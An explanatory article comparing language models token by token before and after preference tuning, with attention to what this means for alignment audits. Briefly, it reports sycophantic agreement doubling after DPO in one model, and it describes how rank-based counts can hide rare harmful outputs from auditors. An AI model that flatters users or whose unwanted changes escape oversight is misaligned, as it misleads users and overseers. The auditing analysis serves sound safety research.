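# Does preference tuning change only a few tokens, and what does that mean for auditing?

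## What preference tuning is and how a change at one token is measured

Preference tuning is a late stage in the training of AI assistants such as ChatGPT. A language model that can already answer questions writes several answers to the same prompt, and people or another model judge which are better. Further training then makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Developers use preference tuning to make answers more helpful, safer and better in tone. Several research groups have compared models word by word before and after assistant training, which includes preference tuning. They found that the two versions make nearly the same next-word predictions at most places in an answer and differ sharply at a few, such as the opening of a refusal.

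The debate about this finding started with *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in its first training on raw text, and alignment then teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, the paper argued, a rather small set of examples should be enough to turn a text predictor into an assistant.

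The finding also matters for alignment audits, in which investigators search a model for hidden or unwanted behaviour without knowing what it is. If training changes the model's predictions at only a few tokens in a text, an auditor who has the model from before and after training could examine those tokens directly. Averaging over whole answers could hide the change.

### From text prediction to preference tuning

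A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token position it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. To write, the model takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling), adds it to the text, and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

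$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it, and $\pi$ is the model. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum with one term per token, so researchers can divide a change in the whole answer's log-probability among its positions.

A language model is first trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result, called a base model, makes a poor assistant because it continues a text instead of replying to it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that is asked "What is the capital of France?" and continues with similar questions about Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training the model on example answers. The objective is still next-token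 prediction, but developers usually exclude the prompt from the loss, so the model learns to write replies rather than predict questions.

Preference tuning comes after SFT. An SFT example gives the model a target at every token, while preferences are judgements on complete answers and also indicate what to avoid. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern that later developers built on. The researchers hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3, at the time OpenAI's main language model, on roughly 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts how much people will like an answer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to push the fine-tuned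 model towards answers with high predicted reward. People preferred the result to the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time. However, the preference signal was noisy, as the contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

Recent models go through more stages. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained an open reasoning model by SFT, then by direct preference optimization (DPO, explained below), then by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a fixed rule checks whether an answer is correct, for example the answer to a mathematics problem. Lambert describes recipes from 2026 in which developers train many specialist models and then merge their skills into one.

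Many studies compare a base model with the finished assistant, so they measure SFT and preference tuning together, a combination usually called alignment tuning. Only a comparison of neighbouring stages isolates preference tuning, and it can reveal side effects that an auditor would want to catch but that the wider comparison hides. The Olmo 3 team released the model from every stage, which makes such a comparison possible. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in the 7-billion-parameter version, the rate of sycophantic agreement (siding with the user whether or not the user is right) more than doubled at the DPO stage, and that the increase persisted through RLVR.

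### The two training objectives

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model gives each answer a single number. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then looks for the model that achieves

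$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\left[ r_\phi(x,y) \right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left( \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \right)$$

In this formula, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model. The reward model is $r_\phi$, with weights $\phi$. $D$ is the set of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts from $D$ and the answers $\pi_\theta$ generates. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Without this penalty, the model could drift into odd text that the reward model scores too highly.

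The reference is normally the SFT model, so the penalty limits how far preference tuning moves a model from its SFT version but does not directly limit its distance from the base model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) explains that in PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for preference tuning, the reward is added only at the last token of the answer, while the penalty applies at every token. The penalty for each token is $\beta$ times the difference between the tuned and reference models' log-probabilities for that token.

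Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to pursue the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. They started from the known solution to the RLHF objective,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left( \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} \right)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best possible model and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$, which would be very expensive to compute, cancels. What remains is a loss, a quantity for training to make small, that depends only on the two language models:

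$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim D}\Big[ \log \sigma\big( \beta\, [\, h_\theta(x, y_w) - h_\theta(x, y_l) \,] \big) \Big]$$

Here $D$ is a set of triples, each with a prompt, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The term $h_\theta(x,y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, so it is positive when the model in training gives an answer a higher probability than the reference does, and negative when it gives a lower one. The other symbols are defined as before. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a strength that is a single number for the whole pair and is larger when the model currently orders the pair wrongly. The formula does not treat opening words or stylistic markers differently from other tokens, so if the resulting change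 is concentrated at a few tokens, the cause must be the preference data and what the model already predicts.

### Four meanings of "concentrated"

When researchers write that the updates from tuning concentrate somewhere, they can mean any of four things:

- Few output positions change: at most places in a text, the old and new models give nearly the same probabilities.
- Few token types change: the differences fall on a short list of words, such as "However" or "sorry", wherever these appear.
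- Gradients are large at few positions: during training, most of the push on the weights comes from a small share of the tokens in the training answers.
- Few weights or internal features change: inside the network, most of the parameters, or most of the patterns of activity, stay as they were.

Evidence that tuning changes few positions is not evidence that it changes few token types. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study of RLVR by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, "the" was among the most frequent tokens at positions where the base and tuned models diverged strongly, yet the two models barely differed at the great majority of its occurrences. The divergence depended on context, so a list of affected words would have been a poor guide to the affected positions.

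Gradients are part of training, and the other three describe its result. All positions share the same weights, so a large gradient from one token in a training example can change predictions at many other tokens, and gradients from different examples can cancel. The size of a weight change is also a poor guide to how much the outputs change. A small adjustment that makes a model answer every question in French would alter its predictions at nearly every position, and a prompt can change a model's answers completely without changing any weights.

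Arguments over the superficial alignment hypothesis have also mixed several kinds of evidence. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) point out that the hypothesis has no precise definition, and that its supporters have variously cited how few examples a model needs, how few parameters must change, and how much a good prompt can do alone. They propose measuring the length of the shortest program that brings a pretrained model up to a given score, and they found that 151 kilobytes could be enough for strong performance on some tasks. This length doesn't show how many tokens change, because even a short program can change every token of the output.

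Zhou and colleagues based their argument on how few examples they needed. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts and answers, and human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. They did not use preference tuning or measure changes at any token position. Lambert thinks the hypothesis is wrong. Lambert argues that a few thousand examples can change a model's style and raise its scores on chat tests, but that these gains do not always carry over to harder skills, and that reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems can improve a base model's results across a set of reasoning tests. This objection is about how much a model improves and leaves open how many token positions change, since a few different choices early in a solution may be enough to lead to a different answer.

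### Measuring the change at one position

A researcher compares two models at a position in a finished text by giving both the same preceding tokens and recording each model's next-token probabilities. Papers commonly use three measures of the difference.

The simplest measure is the chosen token's base rank, its place in the base model's ranking of possible next tokens. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had the tuned model write answers by greedy decoding and found the base rank of each token. They call a position unshifted if the base rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is 4 or more. Only 5% to 7% of positions were shifted in the three pairs of models they compared. Base rank doesn't reflect how confident either model was.

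KL divergence uses all the probabilities. For the tuned model's distribution $P$ and the base model's distribution $Q$ over the vocabulary $V$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v \in V} P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the distributions match and has no upper limit, and exchanging $P$ and $Q$ generally changes it. JS divergence removes both complications by comparing each distribution with their average, $M = \frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

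$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and cannot exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats. The Qwen team chose it for these properties and because it still works when researchers keep only the most probable tokens at each position, as they often do. KL divergence can become infinite in that case, because a token the tuned model uses may be missing from the base model's list.

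Suppose, for example, that only three words could open an answer:

| Token | Base model | Tuned model | Contribution to KL of tuned from base |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.18 |
| Sure | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.11 |
| I | 0.1 | 0.8 | +1.66 |

The KL divergence of tuned from base is about 1.37 nats, and about 1.20 in the other direction. The JS divergence is about 0.28 out of a maximum of 0.69, well above the Qwen team's threshold of 0.1 for high divergence. The most probable opening has changed from "The" to "I", which might mean the response now starts with "I cannot help with that" instead of an explanation. But "I" is the base model's third most probable token, so the position counts as marginal rather than shifted.

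The measures can also disagree in the opposite direction, when the most likely word changes but the probabilities barely move. Suppose a base model gives five words probabilities of 0.22, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18, and tuning changes these to 0.20, 0.20, 0.19, 0.22 and 0.19. The fourth word is now the most likely, so the position counts as shifted, although the KL divergence is only about 0.004 nats. Two studies that both report a small share of changed positions may therefore be counting different positions.

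### Whose text the models read

The result depends on which text is scored as well as on the measure. Lin and colleagues and the Qwen team both scored answers that the tuned model had written, so the base model's prediction at each position was based on the tuned model's earlier words. Once an answer has begun "I cannot help", a base model is likely to continue it as a refusal too, and the later positions will show little change even if the base model alone would have written something different. If the same two models were compared on an answer the base model had written, beginning with "Sure", they could differ at other positions and by other amounts.

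The mathematics of KL divergence has this dependence built in. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use the fact that the divergence between two whole language models is a sum of next-token divergences, averaged over texts that one of the models writes:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[ \sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left( p(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \right) \right]$$

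Here $p$ and $q$ are the two models, and the texts are sampled from $p$. Swapping the models reverses the direction of every term and also changes which texts are averaged over. The RLHF penalty is a sum of this kind, with the model in training as $p$ and the reference model as $q$. A total of 20 nats over a 200-token answer could come from 0.1 nats at every position or from 2 nats at each of ten positions and none elsewhere. The penalty is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires measuring each position separately.

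## Comparing predictions token by token before and after tuning

Lin and colleagues introduced the comparison by base rank in December 2023, and later researchers have used it with small changes. It tests only whether the base model, given the tuned model's text so far, would choose the same next token as the tuned model.

### The original measurement

Lin and colleagues compared three pairs of models with 7 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts from nine existing test sets. Of these prompts, 800 test helpfulness and 200 are adversarial prompts that test whether a model avoids harm. In the best-known result, which covers only Llama-2 and Llama-2-chat, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and the tuned model's token was among the base model's top three at 92.2% of positions. The remaining 7.8% were shifted, which is slightly outside the range of 5% to 7% that the paper's text gives for all three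 pairs. The version published in 2024 reports that 7.8% of positions were shifted for Llama-2-chat, 5.2% for Mistral-Instruct and 4.8% for Vicuna, another assistant built on Llama-2. The correct range is therefore about 5% to 8%. *Alignment as Token Distribution Shifts* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), on the project's website, gives the same range.

The tokens at shifted positions mostly concerned style and safety. They included polite openers ("Thank", "Hello", "Great"), words that start a list ("Here", "including"), and words that introduce a caution or a refusal ("However", "cannot", "sorry"). They also included "Rem", the start of "Remember", which usually introduced a closing reminder. The marker that ends an answer comes first in the lists for all three pairs. Because a fifth of the prompts were adversarial, refusal words probably make up a larger share of these lists than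 they would in ordinary use.

Factual content mostly fell at unshifted positions. When the researchers asked which breed of dog is the smallest, the base model's top choices matched the tuned model's on "Chihuahua" and on the breed's weight and length. The base model could also write the rest of the answer fluently once it had the opening "Thank you for asking! The".

The two models' predictions also became more alike later in an answer. Averaged over the 1,000 answers, KL divergence fell with position, and the base model's probability for the tuned model's token rose to close to 1 near the end. That token's average rank in the base model's predictions dropped below 5 soon after the fifth token.

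Lin and colleagues took these results as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. They also reported that strong base models could match or beat Mistral-Instruct and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat without tuning, if the prompt contained general instructions and three carefully styled example answers. They wrote that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need tuning. They also cited an earlier experiment in which SFT on one instruction dataset cut a 13-billion-parameter Llama model's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 36.9 to 2.8, so tuning can evidently harm a model's performance as well as change its style.

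### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

Only one of the three pairs, Llama-2 and Llama-2-chat, involved preference tuning, in the form of RLHF. Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct were tuned with SFT alone. The Llama-2 pair had the largest share of shifted positions, but its SFT data also differed from that of the other two, so the extra shift can't be attributed to RLHF.

In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared imitation and reinforcement learning more closely. They turned competitive programming problems into exam questions in ordinary prose. They trained some models by SFT on about 114,000 worked solutions, and others on about 10,000 questions with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, here eight, and training favours those that score above the group's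 average. A rule marked each answer right or wrong, so this was RLVR and did not use human preferences.

After SFT, 78.9% of positions were unshifted, 15.6% marginal and 5.5% shifted. After GRPO, 95.1% were unshifted, 4.8% marginal and 0.2% shifted. The shifted words after SFT included "requested", "allowed", "input" and "output", which are typical of exam questions and programming tasks. After GRPO they included "count", "sum", "operation" and "determined". Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model learned much of the training text's surface style from SFT, while GRPO made small changes at points that matter for the reasoning.

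The smaller shift often came with the larger improvement. On Qwen3-4B, one of the three models trained, GRPO raised the average mathematics score from 64.2 to 69.0, while SFT raised it only to 65.0. However, SFT did slightly better than GRPO on general reasoning for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The appendix doesn't name the model behind its token counts, so we can't match the counts to a particular gain. Still, these results are no reason to treat the share of shifted positions as a measure of how much a model has learned.

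Part of the gap between 5.5% and 0.2% probably comes from the source of the training text. GRPO trains a model on its own answers. A token that the model ranks below third rarely appears in those answers, so training has few chances to reinforce it. The SFT solutions came from a different model and contained phrasing that the trained model would not have produced. The GRPO run also used a learning rate five times lower, stopped at 190 steps instead of about 1,500, and included a small KL penalty, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training text. The starting models had already been trained as assistants or reasoners, so the "base" in these counts is not a base model in the usual sense.

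*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found similar results when it compared versions of Qwen3-14B trained on mathematics problems by SFT and by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning version had fewer rank shifts and a consistently lower KL divergence from the original model across tasks. KL divergence uses all the probabilities, so the difference doesn't depend only on where the rank categories begin and end. The KL penalty can't fully explain the difference either, because *Sparse but Critical* reports near-zero divergence at more than 83% of positions for a reinforcement learning recipe without one.

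### Continued pretraining as a control

If a small share of shifted positions indicates superficial change, then training that adds new knowledge should shift many more. Continued pretraining can test this because its purpose is to add knowledge of a particular field. It uses the same next-token objective as the model's first training but a narrower body of text, such as medical writing.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *ADEPT*, continued pretraining several base models on medical and mathematical text. Their method copies the few layers that matter least for general ability and trains only the copies. For comparison, they trained all of a model's weights. They then counted shifted positions on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

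Ordinary pretraining on medical text shifted 5.61% of positions, and on mathematical text 4.37%. With the selective method, the figures were only 2.18% and 1.24%. These shares are similar to or smaller than those for assistant training:

| Source | Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Llama-2 to Llama-2-chat (SFT and RLHF) | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
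| Lin and colleagues | Llama-2 to Vicuna (SFT) | 82.4% | 12.8% | 4.8% |
| Lin and colleagues | Mistral to Mistral-Instruct (SFT) | 82.2% | 12.5% | 5.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Reasoning problems (SFT) | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Reasoning problems (GRPO) | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Medical text, all weights | 75.6% | 18.8% | 5.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Mathematical text, all weights | 85.5% | 10.2% | 4.4% |
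| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Medical text, copied layers only | 88.8% | 9.0% | 2.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Mathematical text, copied layers only | 91.5% | 7.3% | 1.2% |

The medical training improved some models' medical knowledge. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters went from 46.3% to 66.6% on a Chinese medical exam when the researchers trained all its weights, and to 67.0% with the selective method. It is unclear which model the token counts come from, so this gain may belong to a different one. The share of shifted positions alone cannot show that alignment is superficial. If chat training and medical training both shift about 5% of positions, a 5% shift is no evidence of which kind of change took place.

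A defender of the superficial reading could object that the two measurements are not equivalent. Lin and colleagues tested assistants on the kind of prompts assistant training is meant for, whereas most MMLU questions are not about medicine, and medical training might shift many more positions in medical text. The scored text may also differ. Both later studies describe taking each position "in the input text", which suggests they scored existing text instead of answers written by the tuned model.

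These are good reasons not to read much into how close 5.6% and 5.2% are. But the inference still fails, because knowledge takes up few tokens even in a text on the right subject. Suppose a base model would name Sydney as the capital of Australia and training corrects this to Canberra. In a 100-token answer about the city's history and government, the correction may appear at one position. Once "Canberra" is in the context, the base model may predict the rest as well as the tuned model does. If "Canberra" was already the base model's second choice, the position counts as marginal and the answer has no shifted positions.

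Which words shifted is more informative than how many. After the selective medical training, they included "diagnosis", "symptoms" and "prescription", which are very unlike "Thank" and "However". But the shifted words can also fail to reveal the subject of the training. When Zhang and colleagues trained all the weights on medical text, the most shifted tokens included "CIF", "Registered", "median" and a chat-formatting marker, and the researchers saw no particular subject in them. An auditor with only that list would have had trouble guessing that the model had been trained on medical text.

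### What a count of shifted positions leaves out

Much of any text is predictable however a model was trained. When a word spans several tokens, the first usually determines the rest, and grammar, punctuation and names repeated from the prompt leave little choice. Two competent models will agree at such positions even if their training had little in common. If 70% of the tokens in an answer were predictable in this way, a shifted share of 7.8% would be 26% of the positions where there was a real choice. A fairer measure would be the shifted share among positions where the base model was uncertain, reported alongside the share for the whole text.

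The share of shifted tokens also depends heavily on the cut-off between marginal and shifted. Lin and colleagues placed it after the third rank because a model that samples its tokens is still fairly likely to pick its second or third choice. But their tuned models used greedy decoding, which always picks the first choice. Under greedy decoding, the base model would have written a different token at 22.3% of positions in Llama-2-chat's answers, almost three times the shifted share. By the same measure, the GRPO figure rises from 0.2% to about 5%.

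Greedy text also hides changes among the less likely tokens, which is a serious gap for an auditor looking for rare behaviour. Suppose a base model starts a harmful answer to a prompt once in 10,000 attempts, and tuning raises this to once in 100, while a refusal remains the most likely opening for both models. The position counts as unshifted, although users who sample from the tuned model will get the harmful answer 100 times as often. Suppression is equally hard to detect. A word the model has learned to avoid does not appear in its greedy answers, and the position counts as shifted only if the base model ranked the replacement below third.

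Rank also ignores the size of a change, as the two worked examples in the previous section showed, so we can't tell from the number of shifted positions how concentrated the total change is. Take a 200-token answer with ten shifted positions, each with a KL divergence of 2 nats. If the other 190 positions have 0.02 nats each, the shifted positions account for 84% of the total divergence. If the others have 0.1 nats each, the shifted positions account for only 51%, and nearly half of the change is spread over the rest of the answer. In both cases, 5% of positions are shifted. Lin and colleagues published curves of the average divergence at each place in the answer, but these don't show which case is closer to the truth.

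Answer length also affects the share of shifted tokens, because the largest differences come early. Suppose tuning shifts five of the first ten tokens in an answer and 3% of the rest. The shifted share is then about 12% for a 50-token answer and 4% for a 500-token answer, even though tuning has had the same effect at each position. Models trained to reason tend to write long answers. In one of the GRPO runs by Zhang and colleagues, the average answer grew from about 850 to 1,330 tokens during training. Comparing the shifted shares of reasoning models and chat assistants could therefore be misleading unless researchers match the answers for length or report the shares by position.

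### The missing measurement of the preference stage

None of these counts isolates the effect of preference tuning. No published study appears to have counted shifted positions between an SFT model and the DPO or RLHF model trained from it.

Suitable models for this count exist. The Olmo 3 team released its model from every training stage. *Tulu 3* (2024), another open project, also ran DPO from an SFT checkpoint, and trained with PPO on the same prompts to compare the two methods. The count would take little compute because it only requires running two finished models over some answers, whereas DPO training of the smaller Tulu 3 model took ten hours on eight high-end GPUs.

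Two studies have compared an SFT model with its DPO successor by other measures. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared a Llama 3 model trained by repeated rounds of DPO with the SFT checkpoint it started from. Using 1,000 instructions from two public datasets, they estimated the KL divergence between the models at each step of the answer. It was high for the first tokens and fell considerably afterwards. Lin and colleagues found the same decline, but here it can't be a leftover from SFT, because both models had been through the same SFT.

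The result shows where in an answer the change falls, but not how many positions change. A high average over the first tokens could come from large differences in a few answers or moderate differences in most of them. Qi and colleagues conclude that the preference signal itself is concentrated in the early tokens. But they point out that later tokens depend on those already written, which could produce some of the decline even if the signal were spread evenly.

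Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, looked at token types instead of positions. They started from an SFT version of Mistral-7B and ran DPO with several values of $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty. For each token in the vocabulary, they then averaged the change in log-probability,

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

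over the places where it occurred in a held-out set of preferred and rejected answers. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model after DPO and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the SFT model. Most tokens became somewhat less likely, and a small portion of the vocabulary changed far more than the rest. A value of −10 on this scale means that DPO divided a token's typical probability by about 22,000.

The size of this group depended on $\beta$, and more tokens had large changes when the penalty was weaker. The training recipe therefore partly determines how concentrated the change is, so a count from a single DPO model would not be enough to generalize to all preference tuning. Liu and colleagues add that the penalty applies to whole answers and so does little to prevent extreme changes at individual tokens.

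DPO suppressed the marker that ends an answer more than any other token that occurred at least 100 times. As a result, the average answer grew from 205 to 359 tokens with the best-performing value of $\beta$. The same marker was prominent in the comparisons by Lin and colleagues, but there the tuned models ended their answers where the base models would have continued. Assistant training as a whole seems to teach a model to stop, and DPO can then teach it to stop later. A comparison between the base model and the finished assistant shows only the net effect, so a change made in the preference stage can look smaller than it was, or disappear, when it partly reverses what SFT did.

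## Swapping tokens between the original and the tuned model

Comparing two models side by side shows where they pick different tokens, but not whether those differences matter. A tuned model may open with "Great" where the base model would use "Sure", and then give the same answer. Many small differences could also add up over a long text. To test whether the differences matter, researchers let one model write an answer, replace its tokens at a few positions with the other model's, and let the first model continue from the altered text. If a base model performs like the tuned model after a few of its tokens are replaced with the tuned model's, those tokens are enough to produce the improvement. If a tuned model loses its improvement when a few of its tokens are replaced with the base model's, the improvement depends on the tokens that were removed.

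*Sparse but Critical* has the most thorough swap experiment, but it covers RLVR on mathematics, not preference tuning. The experiments on assistants have looser designs.

### What reinforcement learning changed in a mathematics model

The Qwen team compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by RLVR. One version, SimpleRL, used GRPO with fairly tight limits on how much the model could change. The other used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and lets training raise the probability of unlikely tokens faster. The models answered problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, with 32 attempts at each problem.

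On answers written by the trained models, JS divergence from the base model was close to zero at more than 98% of token positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. DAPO changed more positions and also raised accuracy on AIME 2024 more, from the base model's 8.2% to 44.8%, compared with 25.5% for SimpleRL.

The researchers also trained the same base model by SFT on 42,000 solutions from a stronger reasoning model. SFT produced many more positions with high divergence than RLVR did, and the divergence was higher throughout the answer. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always produce sparse changes. A finished assistant has usually been through SFT as well, so the RLVR percentages can't be applied to it.

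For both RLVR models, average divergence was highest at the start of an answer, fell through the middle, and rose slightly at the end, where the model formats its result and stops. But individual answers had isolated spikes throughout. The base model was already confident at most of the positions that barely changed. SimpleRL's large changes were mainly where the base model was uncertain, but DAPO also overrode some of the base model's confident predictions.

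### Forward and reverse swaps

In the swap experiment, one model is the primary model, which writes by default, and the other is the intervention model. Both read the text so far at every position, and a switching rule decides which of them supplies the next token:

$$S_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{prim}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\ \pi_{\mathrm{int}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big) > \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

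Here $\pi_{\mathrm{prim}}$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{int}}$ are the primary and intervention models, and $\varepsilon$ is a threshold set between 0.03 and 0.1 for the Qwen models. When $S_t = 1$, the intervention model samples one token, and then the primary model resumes. In a forward swap, the base model is the primary model and the RLVR model is the intervention model. A reverse swap switches these roles.

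| Problems | RLVR model | Direction | Tokens changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Forward | 3.86% (38) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Reverse | 5% (29) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Forward | 7.8% (280) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Reverse | 10.1% (173) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Forward | 1.53% (13) | 5.3% | over 14% |
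| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Reverse | 4.73% (31) | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Forward | 6.47% (230) | 5% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Reverse | 9.89% (181) | 32% | under 4.5% |

The numbers in brackets are average tokens per answer, excluding positions where the intervention model picked the same token as the primary model. Including those positions raises the first row from 38 tokens to 75, or 7.58% of the answer.

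The researchers also capped the number of swaps and let the primary model finish alone after that. Accuracy rose gradually as they raised the cap in forward swaps, and fell just as gradually in reverse swaps. The first few swaps had a measurable effect, but no single token accounted for the gain.

As a control for the forward swaps, the team replaced tokens at random positions instead of high-divergence ones. Accuracy improved much more slowly, so the choice of positions matters. The reverse swaps had no similar control, which makes them harder to interpret, because switching between two models might damage a long solution even if the particular tokens were unimportant. On AIME 2025, reverse swaps with SimpleRL reduced accuracy to below 4%, lower than the base model's 5.3%, so part of the drop may come from the switching itself. A fair control would insert equally plausible tokens from another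 source at the same positions.

The forward result is also partly a matter of arithmetic. The paper's appendix proves that, if the switching rule uses KL divergence and applies throughout the answer,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\mathrm{mix}} \,\|\, P_{\mathrm{int}}) = \bar{\kappa}\; \mathbb{E}[N_0]$$

where $P_{\mathrm{mix}}$ is the distribution of whole answers from the mixture, $P_{\mathrm{int}}$ is the distribution from the intervention model alone, $N_0$ is the number of positions left to the primary model, and $\bar{\kappa}$ is the average divergence at those positions. Suppose 960 positions stay with the base model and their average divergence is 0.0005 nats. The total is then only about half a nat, and the mixture will write nearly the same answers as the RLVR model. Once the measurements have shown that the remaining positions barely differ, a full set of swaps can hardly fail. The new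 information is in the capped experiments and in how few tokens they needed.

### Which tokens replaced which

At positions where JS divergence exceeded 0.1, the RLVR model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. In about 30% of cases it was already the base model's first choice, and training had only changed its probability. Under DAPO, about 5% of the new first choices had a base probability below 0.01. The Qwen team concludes that RLVR mostly selects among tokens that were already plausible under the base model. The team adds that the rare cases where training promotes an unlikely token may still be important, since they are more common in the stronger model.

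At least 80% of these high-divergence positions would count as unshifted or marginal by base rank, so counting shifted positions would have missed most of the places where the swaps took effect.

In reverse swaps, the base model's tokens led to wrong answers even though they were mostly sensible and a human reader would often have considered them interchangeable with the tuned model's. An auditor could therefore find the right positions and learn little from reading the words there.

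The team then used divergence in training, giving more weight to tokens whose probabilities had recently changed a lot. The average score of a 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of competition problems rose from 42.5 to 45.1. But giving more weight to tokens whose probabilities had changed little raised the score to 44.9, so the experiment gives no reason to think that high-divergence tokens are the only ones worth training on.

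### Guidance from a larger model

Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, ran a similar forward swap with models of different sizes. A base model with 0.6 billion parameters wrote the answers, and a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters supplied one token wherever the two disagreed strongly. The large model supplied about 8% of the tokens. The combination recovered most of the large model's reasoning performance and did better than the version of the small model that its developers had trained to reason.

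The disagreements were most common about 5% of the way through an answer. The researchers classed some words as planning rather than carrying out a step. These words made up 14.1% of the 1% of tokens with the most disagreement, compared with 1.9% of all tokens. The researchers conclude that base models fail mainly when they have to choose an approach.

However, the larger model might choose a better approach because it is larger, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of training. The measure of disagreement is also higher where the base model is uncertain, because Shen and colleagues used cross-entropy, which equals the KL divergence of the base model from the reasoning model plus the base model's uncertainty. Two identical models would still get a high score wherever they were unsure. This explains at least part of the reported overlap between disagreement and uncertainty.

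### Turning a base model into an assistant

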